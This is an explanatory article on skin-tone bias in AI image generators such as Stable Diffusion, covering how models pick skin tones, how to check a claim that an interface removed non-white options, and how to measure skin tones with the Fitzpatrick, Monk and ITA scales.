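# Skin-tone bias in AI image generators, and the claim that a Stable Diffusion interface removed non-white options

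## How an image generator comes to choose a skin tone

A text-to-image model is a trained network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Anyone can download and run Stable Diffusion, which the CompVis research group in Munich, the company Stability AI and the dataset builders LAION released in August 2022. Other such models, including Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, run on the companies' own servers. People who ask for a picture of a person often don't specify a skin colour, but the picture shows one anyway. When the colours across many pictures lean heavily one way, usually towards light skin, researchers call this skin-tone bias. The menus, presets and filters around a model can strengthen that lean, and they can also block explicit requests for darker skin.

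### From prompt to picture

A user types a prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", into an interface, the program with menus, presets and settings through which people use a model. For Stable Diffusion, the steps that follow are public. *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (2022), a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model's files, shows them in code.

Stable Diffusion first passes the prompt through a text encoder, a network that turns text into numbers. The encoder pads the prompt to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces 768 numbers for each. It comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had earlier trained to match pictures with captions, and Stable Diffusion's developers used it unchanged, so the generator inherits whatever CLIP associates with a word like "doctor". *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) compared CLIP's numbers for "doctor" with those for "male doctor" and "female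 doctor", on a scale where 1 means that two sets of numbers point the same way. The male version scored 0.962 and the female 0.947. For "firefighter" the gap was wider, 0.971 against 0.919, and for "nurse" the female version scored higher. These figures concern gender, and the doctor gap is small, but a word that looks neutral can evidently carry a bias before any image is generated. CLIP's numbers also seem to reflect race. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) describes steering a newer model, FLUX.1-dev, by adding a set of numbers for a race or gender to CLIP's summary of the prompt.

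Next the program fills a 64-by-64 grid with random numbers, four to a cell. This is the noise that it will turn into a picture. A single number, the seed, determines the noise, so the same seed with the same settings gives the same image. The grid is a compressed version of a full-size picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced the compression in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) because removing noise from full-size images took too much computing.

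The program then removes the noise gradually, over about 50 rounds. In each round, a network uses the grid and the prompt's numbers to predict which part of the grid is noise, and another routine subtracts some of it. The prompt influences every round through cross-attention, in which the network computes a weight for each token in each region of the grid and mixes in the token's numbers accordingly. Rombach and colleagues trained the network by adding noise to pictures and scoring how closely it predicted that noise. When captions are supplied, a network can only predict the noise well by learning what pictures with a given caption tend to look like, including people's skin tone.

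One setting exaggerates the prompt's pull. At every step the program predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with empty text, and combines the two:

noise used = noise(empty) + g × (noise(prompt) − noise(empty))

Here g is the guidance scale, which Hugging Face's guide sets to 7.5. A higher value makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, and a very high one makes the pictures less diverse. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that changing the scale can also shift the mix of people, so one model may draw a different population of doctors at two settings.

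Finally, a decoder expands the cleaned grid into 512 by 512 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. Every pixel of a doctor's face needs a colour, so the image has to show a skin tone even if the prompt doesn't mention one. The tone then results from the numbers that encode the prompt, the starting noise and the patterns the network learned in training, without anyone choosing it.

Researchers differ on when a person's features form during image generation. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) tracked FLUX.1 as it drew an Iranian person. Age and a beard formed within the first three steps and gender at the seventh, and little changed after the twentieth. *LightFair* (2025) followed a picture of a doctor and found that gender was almost impossible to make out 30 percent of the way through, and that hair and facial features appeared only late. Neither example tracked skin tone. The findings may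 differ partly because *OASIS Uncovers* calculated a score for each attribute, while *LightFair* went by how the half-finished image looked.

The starting noise also affects skin tone. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a search for noise that makes a neutral prompt produce a person of a chosen race and gender. The search sometimes fails, particularly for rarer combinations of group and occupation. But because anyone can attempt it, one image of a light-skinned doctor proves very little, and different starting noise might produce a different doctor. Prompt words that don't describe skin can also change its tone. *TrueSkin* (2025) reports that mentioning braided hair in a FLUX.1-dev prompt tends to darken the skin, even when the prompt asks for "pale".

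The same method is still in use. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models that edit photographs on instruction in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, and all three turned text into numbers and removed noise in 28 to 50 steps. Less is public about how Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 work, so outsiders mostly have to study the images they produce.

### The model and the interface

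The model includes everything from the text encoder to the decoder. The text box is part of the interface, which is often made by different people.

One example is the Stable Diffusion web UI, which most users call AUTOMATIC1111, after the name its author uses. Ecosyste.ms' *Stable Diffusion web UI*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the project's own description, dates the code repository to 22 August 2022, the day Hugging Face published its guide. The program opens in a web browser, usually on the user's own computer. Its open-source licence lets anyone read, change and republish the code on the same terms, and by May 2025 the project had more than 28,000 forks, copies that their owners can change separately. A person who complains about "the Stable Diffusion interface" may be looking at any of these copies or at something else.

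Users control the web UI mainly by typing. They enter a prompt and a negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain, and they can set the number of steps, the guidance scale and the seed. TechTactician's *Automatic1111 Stable Diffusion WebUI All Basic Settings Explained*, a hobbyist guide, suggests 20 to 30 steps and a guidance scale of 5 to 7. A seed of −1 produces a new random seed each time. A dropdown called Styles holds pieces of prompt that users have saved. The project's long feature list includes no skin-tone menu, but it mentions many community extensions, and an extension could add one.

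The web UI can also swap checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Version 1.10.0 of the program added support for Stable Diffusion 3, according to a copy of its changelog on Hugging Face, and SemanticDiff's list of proposed changes shows that programmers were still submitting them in September 2026. Two people can therefore use the same interface with models that behave quite differently, or use the same model with different menus. The claim that a Stable Diffusion interface removed its non-white skin-tone options is about what the interface displays, so evidence about how a model behaves can't settle it.

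### Defaults, options and filters

A default is what the tool produces when the user leaves a feature unspecified. Rombach and Patrick Esser warned in the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the notice that developers publish alongside a model, that "white and western cultures are often set as the default". They attributed this to training pictures with mostly English captions. Stability AI repeated the warning almost word for word for version 2.1.

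Newer commercial models have strong defaults too. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", 400 times each per model. Face-analysis software classed 3,085 of the 3,200 faces as white. Nearly 90 percent of GPT's pictures fell into the two lightest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sun, and the three darkest types barely occurred. Users can still ask for a darker-skinned person, but they may not get the tone they request. *TrueSkin* tested three open models, including FLUX.1-dev, with prompts that named a skin tone, and found gaps between the tone requested and the tone delivered.

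An option is a choice that the interface offers explicitly, such as a menu entry. Suppose an avatar app has no text box and a skin menu that runs "fair, light, medium, tan". The model underneath might draw very dark skin well, but the user has no way to request it. If the app also had a text box, the user could type the request, though the gap in the menu would still be an insult and a nuisance. The web UI is closer to this second case, since a typed prompt reaches the model whatever the menus contain.

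A filter is a rule that blocks or removes prompts, training images or outputs. A hypothetical service might try to prevent racist pictures with a block list that refuses any prompt about people containing the word "Black". It would return an error for "a Black doctor" but accept "a doctor" and generate one with the model's default skin tone.

Real filters have also affected some groups more than others, though less directly. Stable Diffusion can check its finished pictures for sexual content and replace any that fail with a black square. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, generated 50 pictures with version 2.1 from the prompt "a front-facing photo of a woman from Venezuela", and the filter replaced eight of them. A Venezuelan woman they interviewed was at first "too mad to talk", and she noticed that several of the pictures that had passed the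 filter were sexualised as well. The fault began in the model, and the filter hid part of it but also left fewer pictures of Venezuelan women. Filters can also act before training, as when Stability AI used a detector to screen version 2.1's training pictures for sexual material.

### Why skin tone is not race

Skin tone is the visible lightness and colour of skin in an image, and a program can estimate it from pixels. Race is a social category that depends on ancestry, on how people identify themselves and on how others treat them, none of which is in the pixels. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) observes that the usual definitions of diversity rest on the social categories of people living in the world. But a generated person has no ancestry and cannot say how they identify, so a race label on the picture is only a guess about how viewers would read the face.

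Which generator looks less skewed in Balestri's results depends on whether one counts race labels or measures skin colour. The software classed 38 of GPT's 1,600 faces as Black and none of Gemini's. Yet Gemini's faces had darker skin on average. On the ten-point Monk scale, where 10 is darkest, they averaged roughly 4.2 to 5.1 depending on the prompt, against about 3.5 for GPT's. Some of Gemini's faces reached Fitzpatrick type V, which none of GPT's did.

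Measuring skin tone from an image's colours can also mislead. Balestri noticed that both generators often gave women blush and warm make-up, which shifts the measurement towards darker skin even when the underlying skin tone is the same. Lighting can do the same.

A complaint that "non-white" options were removed uses a term for race to describe a menu of skin colours. A menu that stopped at medium brown could suit many people who are not white and still lack a match for a dark-skinned Nigerian or Tamil user.

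### Harm from pictures and harm from refusals

Ghosh and colleagues use a common distinction between allocational and representational harm. An allocational harm denies people an opportunity or a resource. If a hiring program rejects applicants because of their race, each of them has lost a job and could in principle bring a complaint. A representational harm comes from how a group is shown, or from its not being shown. When a generator draws every doctor with light skin, no one is denied an opportunity or a resource, and the harm is spread thinly over everyone who sees the pictures, which makes it easier to dismiss and harder to prove.

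Erasure, in which a group appears rarely or never, is the form that matters most for missing skin tones. One of the 14 people whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, a Canadian man of Asian descent, identified with none of the pictures for "person from Canada" and "man from Canada". A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh had the same experience with the pictures for her own country. "We're small but we're there," she said. People can detect erasure only by looking at a set of pictures.

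Stereotyping means showing a group through an overgeneralised and often negative belief about it. A Pakistani woman in the same study said that almost everyone in the pictures of people from Pakistan looked rural. Stereotyping and erasure can easily occur together. For example, a generator that readily drew dark-skinned cleaners but never dark-skinned doctors would do both.

Lightening is different because it starts from a photograph of a real person. Seo and colleagues took 84 portraits, balanced by race, gender and age, and had the three editing models apply 20 instructions to each, such as showing the person as a senior executive or a cleaner. No instruction mentioned skin tone or race. Of the 5,040 resulting images, 62 to 71 percent had lighter skin, depending on the editor. The editors lightened many people in every group, but the share was 72 to 75 percent for Indian and Black sitters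 and 44 percent for White sitters.

Two AI models did that scoring. When Seo and colleagues had people rate 500 of the edited pictures, the average shift was much smaller, about 3.2 on a scale where 3 means no change, compared with 3.5 to 3.6 from the AI scorers on the same pictures. The human ratings still differed significantly between racial groups, so the unequal treatment seems well supported, though the size of the effect is less certain. Unlike erasure, lightening can be seen in a single case, by comparing the edited picture with the original photograph.

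The two broad kinds of harm are not always easy to separate. The list of representational harms that Ghosh and colleagues use includes poorer quality of service for some groups, which is close to denial. A customer who pays for the invented avatar app and finds no tone for their own skin has been left out of the app's range of skin tones, and has also bought a product that works less well for them than for customers whose skin tone it offers.

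## Checking the claim that an interface removed non-white skin tones

The claim is that an interface to Stable Diffusion once offered a range of skin tones and then removed the non-white ones. Web searches turn up no report that names the interface, version or date, and no code change, changelog entry or user complaint that fits the story. It could still have happened, because people have published tens of thousands of forks and add-ons for Stable Diffusion, many with hardly any users, and a small menu change could easily go unreported. The claim is unconfirmed, and settling it would require examining the software.

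Search engines also cover the best-known interface, AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, badly. Nelson Chen, a contributor to the project, explained in a note on a code change that search engines skip its wiki because any user of GitHub, the site that hosts the code, can edit it. When Chen wrote, they had indexed none of the wiki's pages on GitHub and only seven from an outside copy. The project also has a very large number of proposed code changes and problem reports. GitHub numbers both in a single sequence, and SemanticDiff lists a proposed change numbered 17,484. A complaint about skin tones could be among them, in words that nobody has thought to search for.

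The nearest documented case is Restyle, an app feature from the Ukrainian company Reface. It used Stable Diffusion to redraw users' photos and lightened some people's skin. In *Combating whitewashing in Restyle*, Reface says it responded by assessing the skin colour in the original photo more accurately and adjusting the commands that the app gave the model. It wouldn't promise the right tone every time, because Stable Diffusion "is kind of a black box". Lightening skin in a photo is a different fault from leaving a skin tone out of a menu. Nothing connects Restyle to the claim, although someone retelling the story loosely could turn "the app made me white" into "the app removed dark skin".

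### Identifying the program

Suppose a user posts a screenshot of a menu listing "pale, fair, tan" and writes that "brown" and "black" were there before the last update. The menu might belong to AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, its fork Forge, a separate program such as ComfyUI or Fooocus, or a commercial website that keeps its code private. The person checking the complaint needs the program's name, the version numbers before and after the update, and a list of any installed extensions.

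If the user has the web UI or a fork of it, running `git remote -v` in the program's folder usually prints the web address the copy came from, which identifies the fork. The web UI also normally writes the prompt, seed and settings into each image file, along with a short code that identifies the checkpoint, and newer versions add their version number. Comparing this data in pictures from before and after the update may show that something besides the menu changed, such as the checkpoint.

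The claim looks unlikely for the main web UI, since the project's feature list includes no skin-tone menu. AUTOMATIC1111's GitHub profile doesn't point to one either. Besides the web UI, its most popular repositories (folders of code with their history) are a background remover, a pixelation tool, a prompt generator, a showcase of features and an index of extensions. An earlier version of the web UI could still have had a skin-tone menu that was later removed, but an extension or a fork is more likely to have one.

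### Searching the code history

Programmers on GitHub store their code with Git, a system that keeps every saved change, or commit, together with its date, its author's name and a short note. Someone who downloads a repository with its full history can ask Git for every commit that added or removed a particular phrase:

`git log --all -S"skin tone"`

The `-S` option lists commits that changed how many times the phrase occurs in a file, so it should find both the commit that added a menu entry and the one that deleted it. The `--all` option extends the search to every branch, or parallel line of work, in the downloaded copy. The checker can then open a commit and read the lines it removed.

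The search can miss the relevant code if it uses the wrong terms. A programmer might have written "skin color", "complexion" or "Fitzpatrick", or might have listed the tones without any of these terms. It's best to start with the exact words in the user's screenshot. Some extensions translate the interface, so a label that a user saw in Japanese or Spanish may exist only in a translation file, possibly in a different repository.

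A matching commit shows when the options were removed and which ones. The whole commit should be read, because it may also add a replacement. If it deleted five named tones but added a slider from very light to very dark, users ended up with more choice than before. The commit message may also give a reason for the removal, such as a fault in the menu. If it doesn't, readers can't tell from the deletion alone why the programmer made it.

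If Git finds nothing, that wording was probably never in the repository, at least in the history that survives. The repository's owner can rewrite its history and publish the altered version. Forks made before the alleged removal would normally still have the old commits, so the checker can run the same search in one of them.

The web UI's changelog is quicker to read than its Git history but less complete. It records some deletions. For example, the entry for version 1.10.0 lists the removal of an outdated setting for samplers, the routines that subtract noise from the picture, and links to the code change. The removal of a skin-tone menu might have been listed in the same way, but the entries from 1.9.1 to 1.10.1 don't mention one. However, maintainers choose what to include in a changelog and may summarize a dozen small interface changes in a few words, so a missing entry is much weaker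 evidence than an empty result from Git.

### Extensions, complaints and archived pages

Extensions have their own repositories, so the main program's history doesn't cover them. AUTOMATIC1111's index of extensions is a sensible place to start, because its history shows when someone added or removed an extension. Removal from the index would make an extension harder to find without deleting it from computers that already had it, and a new user might well describe that as a removed feature. For each extension that offered skin tones, the checker repeats the Git search in that extension's repository.

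Nobody can check every fork, since AUTOMATIC1111's profile shows about 30,300 of them. It is more practical to check the user's own copy first and then widely used forks.

Saved styles, which the web UI keeps in a file on the user's computer, are easy to overlook. If a friend or a hosting company set the program up, the file may have come with entries such as "dark skin portrait". Whoever maintains that installation could delete them, and the change would not appear on GitHub. The evidence would then be an old copy of the file.

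Users report problems on GitHub's issue tracker, which has its own search box. The search should include closed reports, since maintainers close reports they have dealt with or rejected. A complaint with a date and a screenshot would show that a user found something missing, and a maintainer's reply might explain what had happened. The complaint alone wouldn't establish the cause, because users often can't tell whether a menu, a preset or the model has changed.

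The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages, including project descriptions and manuals. If a copy from March shows "brown" in the menu and a copy from May doesn't, the entry disappeared from the page between those dates. For a commercial website with private code, such a pair may be the best evidence an outsider can get. However, many pages have no copy from the right month, and the Archive often fails to capture menus that a program draws only after the page has loaded, so a gap in the archive isn't evidence for or against a removal.

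### Running the versions before and after

The most direct test is to install the versions from before and after the update in separate folders and compare them. Both copies need the same checkpoint file and extensions, so that only the suspected part differs. The person checking first compares the menus and takes screenshots, then generates a picture in each copy from the same typed prompt, with the same seed, number of steps, guidance scale, sampler and image size. If the update changed only the menu, the two pictures should match closely.

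Pictures from two versions of a program can differ for technical reasons unrelated to skin tone. Certain speed settings make pictures vary slightly from run to run, so the checker should generate the picture twice in the old version before comparing it with the new one. Both versions should also run on the same machine, because the same seed can produce different noise on different hardware. Version 1.6.0 of the web UI added a setting to let other computers reproduce pictures made with Nvidia graphics cards. It also reworked three samplers, so a picture made with one of them could change after the update. One lighter face may be an accident of the seed, so it takes a large batch of pictures to show that skin tones have shifted overall.

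An old version of the web UI may fail to install. According to *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository*, an AI-generated account posted by lzwjava, Stability AI deleted a repository that the installer downloads, and the project's maintainers switched the installer to a community copy. An older installer would still look for the original and stop with the message "Repository not found". The account needs checking because it is AI-generated, and anyone who gets that message can check the address in it.

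A dark skin tone can be missing for at least four reasons, and checking the code together with the two installed versions is usually enough to distinguish them.

| Cause | In the code | In the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted menu entry | A commit takes out the label | The entry is gone, but the same typed prompt gives matching pictures |
| Changed preset | The label remains, but the prompt text or settings behind it differ | The same entry gives different pictures, and restoring the old text and settings brings back the old ones |
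| Swapped checkpoint | The label remains, and the default model may differ | Pictures differ when each version uses its own checkpoint and match when both use the same one |
| Bug | The label remains, but the code that displays or applies it fails | The entry doesn't appear or has no effect, sometimes with an error message |

Only a deleted entry would match the claim as worded, but users could honestly report any of the four changes as a removal. Two can also happen at once, for example when an update introduces a new checkpoint and rewrites the presets to suit it.

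A swapped checkpoint is perhaps the easiest change to mistake for something else, because the menus look the same. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion’s Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2026) compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, using a list of 93 stigmatised identities. Skin in the XL pictures was 13.53 percent darker and 23.76 percent less red than in pictures from the earlier models. A user whose interface went back from XL to an older checkpoint might therefore see lighter-skinned people even if no menu options had been removed. The difference may not be the same size for ordinary prompts such as "a doctor", which don't mention a stigmatised identity. Because a different checkpoint could change skin tones, the main comparison has to use the same checkpoint for every version of the interface, with a further run in which each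 version loads its own default.

The web UI has also had bugs that made controls disappear. The changelog for version 1.9.0 lists a possible fix for a reload button that sometimes didn't appear, and a fix for a built-in extension that could crash the whole interface by referring to a setting that didn't exist. The same version let users hide some image-processing controls on purpose. In cases like these, a control is missing from the screen even though its code is still there. So before calling an entry deleted, the checker should start the program with its default settings and look for error messages. If the entry is still missing, a complaint to the maintainers can cite the exact commit that removed it.

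### The Discord ban and the GitHub suspension

AUTOMATIC1111 has been at the centre of two public disputes, and both involved a removal. Someone searching for a scandal about this interface is most likely to find these disputes.

The first dispute followed an October 2022 leak from NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures. According to novelai.dev, a Chinese-language guide, the web UI gained support for hypernetworks, small add-on networks that alter what a model draws. Critics accused the developer of using stolen code, which the developer denied. The operators of Stable Diffusion's Discord server banned AUTOMATIC1111 that month.

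The ban soon came up at a public question session with the founder of Stability AI. In the transcript, *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, edited by Drennan, one participant wanted an official statement on why the developer had been banned and why NovelAI had used the developer's code. The argument was about code, with each side accused of copying the other's. Neither the question nor the accusation that the developer denied involved skin tone.

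The second dispute was shorter. On 5 January 2023 GitHub suspended AUTOMATIC1111's account, and the web UI's repository went offline with it. PopTopic's *Automatic1111 banned on Github* repeated reports that artists on YouTube had organised a campaign to flag the account. The article discusses AI bias in general terms, but it describes the cause of the suspension as unclear and doesn't link it to skin tone.

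GitHub soon restored the account. PopTopic's follow-up article, *Stable Diffusion* (2023), repeated the theory about mass reports from opponents of AI art. It added that some users suspected Microsoft, which owns GitHub and had recently launched an image generator called VQ-Diffusion, of wanting to remove a rival. The article says that the cause was unknown and that nobody had given an official explanation. PopTopic isn't a careful source on technical matters, since the same article describes Stable Diffusion as a tool for compressing data. Its date for the suspension is useful, but its theories are only rumours. Web searches turn up no statement from GitHub or the developer, though one may exist in a chat log or an issue thread.

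The entire web UI was unavailable from its usual address for a few days at most. Neither dispute supports the claim unless a commit or statement turns up that connects it to skin tones.

### A game mod that did remove non-white characters

Outside image generation, there is a well-documented case of software that did what the claim describes. In 2016, the space strategy game *Stellaris*, published by Paradox, had a mod (a player-made package of altered game files) called "European Phenotype and Names Only (White Humans)". PC Invasion's *Stellaris “European only” mod pulled by Paradox* reported that the mod removed every non-white human character and left only European names. Paradox pulled it from the Steam Workshop, where players share mods, and Susana Meza Graham, the company's chief operating officer, issued a statement about the decision that evening.

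The report includes most of the details missing from the Stable Diffusion claim: the mod's exact name, where players could download it, what it removed, the company that acted and an executive who answered for the decision. A reader who doubted the story could look for the statement, or find someone who still had the mod and inspect its files. Comparable evidence for the Stable Diffusion claim would be a named extension with a page, a version number and a commit that deleted the darker tones.

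Searching titles for "skin" or "non-white" would have missed the mod, because its title contains neither term, but searching for "phenotype" or "white humans" would have found it.

The mod removed non-white characters, but only for players who installed it. Paradox then removed the mod from the Workshop, which made the all-white version harder to get. A hurried reader could easily take a headline about a publisher "removing" a skin-colour mod to mean that the publisher had removed non-white characters. An author can also upload a withdrawn mod again, perhaps under a new name, so a page that is online today doesn't show that the publisher never took the mod down.

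The same confusion could arise with an image generator. An extension might limit a skin-tone menu to light shades for people who install it, and the maintainers might then remove that extension from their index. Someone could truthfully report that "they removed the skin-tone extension", and a reader who didn't know what it did might conclude that the maintainers had removed the dark tones.

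## Measuring the skin tones a generator produces

A code history can show that someone deleted a menu entry. But an auditor has to generate a batch of pictures and measure them to find out how often a model draws dark skin when the prompt doesn't ask for it, and how reliably it does so when the prompt does. Deciding what colour the skin in a picture is, and what to compare the tally with, is harder than the arithmetic.

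### Writing the prompts

An audit needs three sets of prompts. Neutral prompts, such as "a person", show which skin tones the generator produces by default. Prompts that name an occupation show whether the default changes with the job, and prompts that name a skin tone show whether users can get that tone by asking for it.

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) prompted for occupations with "A person who works as a", followed by the job. They wrote similar prompts for places and surnames, 50 of each. Every prompt also asked for a photorealistic portrait of one person looking at the camera against a clean background, like an ID photo. Faces in such pictures are easier to measure, but the extra wording could change who appears, and few users would type it. Running some of the prompts without it would be a useful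 check.

*TrueSkin* offers a workable design for testing requested tones, with 200 pictures per tone from each model. Its prompts also varied the hairstyle, clothing, lighting, background and camera distance. Since a hairstyle can shift the skin tone, an auditor should combine each description with every tone. If braids appear only in the prompts for brown skin, the auditor can't tell whether "braids" or "brown" darkened the skin in the picture.

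### Generating the pictures and keeping a log

The auditor fixes and records the settings before generating any images. For Stable Diffusion, these include the checkpoint, the interface version and every generation setting, including any negative prompt. The auditor also records the date, because a company can change a commercial model without telling anyone. Balestri used the versions available on 28 January 2026. Some services rewrite prompts before the model receives them, and the log should include the rewritten text if the service reveals it.

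The auditor also needs to choose the seeds in advance, for example 1 to 100, and use the same list for every prompt. An auditor who replaces ugly or odd pictures with new ones is no longer taking a random sample. If a service has no seed setting, the auditor can repeat the request in a new session each time, so that earlier requests can't influence later ones. In published audits, Wilson and colleagues generated 50 pictures per prompt and Mucher and colleagues generated 100.

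The auditor logs every attempt, including refusals, blacked-out pictures and pictures without a visible face. Suppose the auditor requests "a doctor with dark skin" 100 times, the service refuses 30 times, and 63 of the 70 pictures show dark skin. The report should include both the success rate among the pictures, 90 percent, and the success rate among all requests, 63 percent.

A person should check the pictures that the software can't process. Wilson and colleagues excluded pictures in which skin filled less than 10 percent of the frame, a sensible way to avoid mistaking a beige wall for a face. But if the software misses dark faces more often than light ones, dropping its failures makes the generator look more biased than it is. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, tried an automatic method of finding skin and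 saw it pick up background and miss parts of faces, particularly dark ones.

### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

Thomas Fitzpatrick based his 1975 scale on a questionnaire that asked people how red their skin was a day after their first unprotected sun exposure of the summer, and how tanned it was after a week (Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd, 2018, *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*). He used the answers to sort white people into types I to IV. Dermatologists later added type V for brown skin and type VI for dark skin, and based both on colour or ethnic origin rather than on how the skin burned.

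Fitzpatrick types describe how skin reacts to the sun. A generated person's skin has no such reaction, so assigning it a type means guessing from colour. The scale is a poor measure of colour even for real people. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, measured patients' skin with a colorimeter, a device pressed against the body. People with the same Fitzpatrick type varied widely in colour, and the types overlapped more than the Monk tones did. The scale also puts most of the variety in dark skin into two types.

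The Monk scale has ten colour swatches. Google released it in 2022 after working with the sociologist Ellis Monk to represent a broader range of people. A rater picks the swatch closest to the skin tone in a picture. The scale is better suited to generated images because raters judge only appearance, though adjacent swatches are hard to tell apart.

### Calculating the individual typology angle

The individual typology angle, or ITA, replaces the rater with a formula. Software marks the skin in a picture and converts its colour from red, green and blue values into a system called L\*a\*b\*. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a\* value runs from green to red and b\* from blue to yellow. Then

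ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180 / π

where the last part converts the result into degrees. Lighter skin has a higher angle.

For a face with L\* 65 and b\* 18, subtracting 50 from L\* leaves 15, and 15 / 18 is 0.83, whose arctangent is about 40 degrees. A darker face with L\* 40 and b\* 15 gives −10 / 15, or −0.67, and an angle of about −34 degrees. *True to Tone?* (2026) sets out the usual six classes, in which the first face is intermediate and the second is dark. Both are near a class boundary. The first would count as light if its L\* rose to 66, and the second would count as brown if its L\* rose to 42.

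Other papers divide skin tones differently. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019) has no separate class for brown skin, and *TrustSkin* (2025) uses only three groups.

| ITA | Usual six classes | Dermatology scheme of 2019 | *TrustSkin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 55° | Very light | Very light | Light |
| 41° to 55° | Light | Light | Medium |
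| 28° to 41° | Intermediate | Intermediate | Medium from 30°, dark below |
| 10° to 28° | Tan | Tanned | Dark |
| −30° to 10° | Brown | Dark | Dark |
| Below −30° | Dark | Dark | Dark |

A face at 20 degrees is therefore tan in two schemes and dark in the third. An auditor who chose the scheme after seeing the pictures could make a generator look much better or worse, so auditors have to define "dark" beforehand.

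A more basic problem with ITA is that its classes come from more than 35,000 measurements of people of European ancestry, according to Weir and colleagues. The formula also ignores a\*, so it misses much of the difference between reddish and yellowish skin. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) recommends reporting lightness and hue separately instead. Hue is the angle arctan(b\* / a\*), which increases from redder to yellower skin. Recording L\*, a\* and b\* for every picture lets others calculate whichever measure they prefer.

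### How light, make-up and style change the reading

Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, warn that a person at the darkest point of the Monk scale can look like a 3 under intense light. The colour of the light also affects ITA. If a sunset glow raises b\* to 30 in both of the worked examples and leaves lightness unchanged, the first face drops from 40 degrees to 27 and becomes tan, while the second rises from −34 to −18 and becomes brown. The light face counts as darker and the dark face as lighter because a larger b\* always pulls the angle towards zero.

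Wilson and colleagues asked for daylight and a neutral background in their prompts, which makes skin tone easier to measure. Balestri instead corrected the colours afterwards, using the background as a reference for white. This can go wrong when the background really is cream or pink. Blush and foundation are harder to correct for, but sampling several parts of the face at least keeps the result from depending only on the cheeks. The median skin colour is also less affected by a shiny forehead or a shadow than the average is.

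Some pictures have no meaningful ITA. A black-and-white portrait has a b\* near zero, which drives the angle towards 90 or −90 degrees, and orange skin in a cartoon may represent almost any skin tone. Human raters can try to judge the skin tone in these pictures, with an option to answer "can't tell".

An auditor unsure of the skin tone in a photograph could in principle measure the person photographed, though even that might not settle the matter. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) used two commercial devices on the foreheads of 52 people, and the average ITA readings differed by about 36 degrees. One participant who reported having the lightest Fitzpatrick type got a reading in the dark class. A generated face has no real person behind it to measure, so an auditor can assess only the colour of the pixels and the skin tone that viewers see after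 allowing for the light. The skin tone viewers see is closer to what matters for representational harm.

### People and software as raters

When Matias and colleagues had people rate photographs on the Monk scale, the raters chose the same swatch only 38.8 percent of the time but came within one step 88 percent of the time. Counting people in a broad group such as Monk 7 to 10 is therefore more reliable than counting those at exactly Monk 7, although faces near the group's edge can still be misclassified. *TrueSkin* initially tried the Monk scale and a 36-colour scale, but settled on six named tones because raters reached a consensus on fewer than 30 percent of the pictures.

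Ratings also vary with where the raters live. Schumann and colleagues had professional photographers in India and the United States rate the same woman or man, whom Monk had placed at 6. The Indian photographers mostly chose 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. With trained raters from five countries, the median rating was within one point of Monk's for 18 of 19 people. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten raters for a difficult picture, two from each of five regions. One from each region is probably enough when the light is good.

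Labelling thousands of pictures by hand takes a lot of labour, which makes software appealing. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) notes in ITA's favour that it gives the same answer each time. But if the formula reads a shadow as brown skin, it will repeat that error every time. On *TrueSkin*'s deliberately varied pictures, ITA picked the right one of six tones only 25 percent of the time, not much better than guessing. Multimodal models, which can describe pictures in words, were right 40 to 49 percent of the time and leaned towards lighter tones.

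A classifier trained to measure skin tone does better. Matias and colleagues built one that was accurate to within one step on the Monk scale for 87 percent of their own test photographs, about as often as the human raters agreed with each other. The figure fell to about 70 percent on two outside collections. All the photographs showed real people, so anyone using the classifier on generated images should first test it on generated images.

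An AI model's ratings of pictures can agree well with people's overall and still be seriously wrong about individual pictures. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), human and AI ratings of visible traits such as race, gender and age had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. But people gave one picture of a person driving a golf cart an average rating of 4.25, while an AI model gave it 0.

Even an accurate classifier can produce a badly wrong count when one group is rare. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) explains that the error depends on the accuracy for each group, which an average hides. Suppose 8 percent of the people in a generator's images have dark skin, and the software labels 90 percent of dark faces and 90 percent of the others correctly. In every 100 faces, it correctly labels 7.2 of the 8 dark ones but also mislabels 9.2 of the other 92 as dark. The reported share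 is 16.4 percent, about twice the true share. A second classifier that labels 81 percent of dark faces and 99 percent of the others correctly has the same average accuracy across the two groups, but reports 7.4 percent.

An auditor who knows the error rates can undo the distortion:

true share = (reported share − false alarms) / (correct detections − false alarms)

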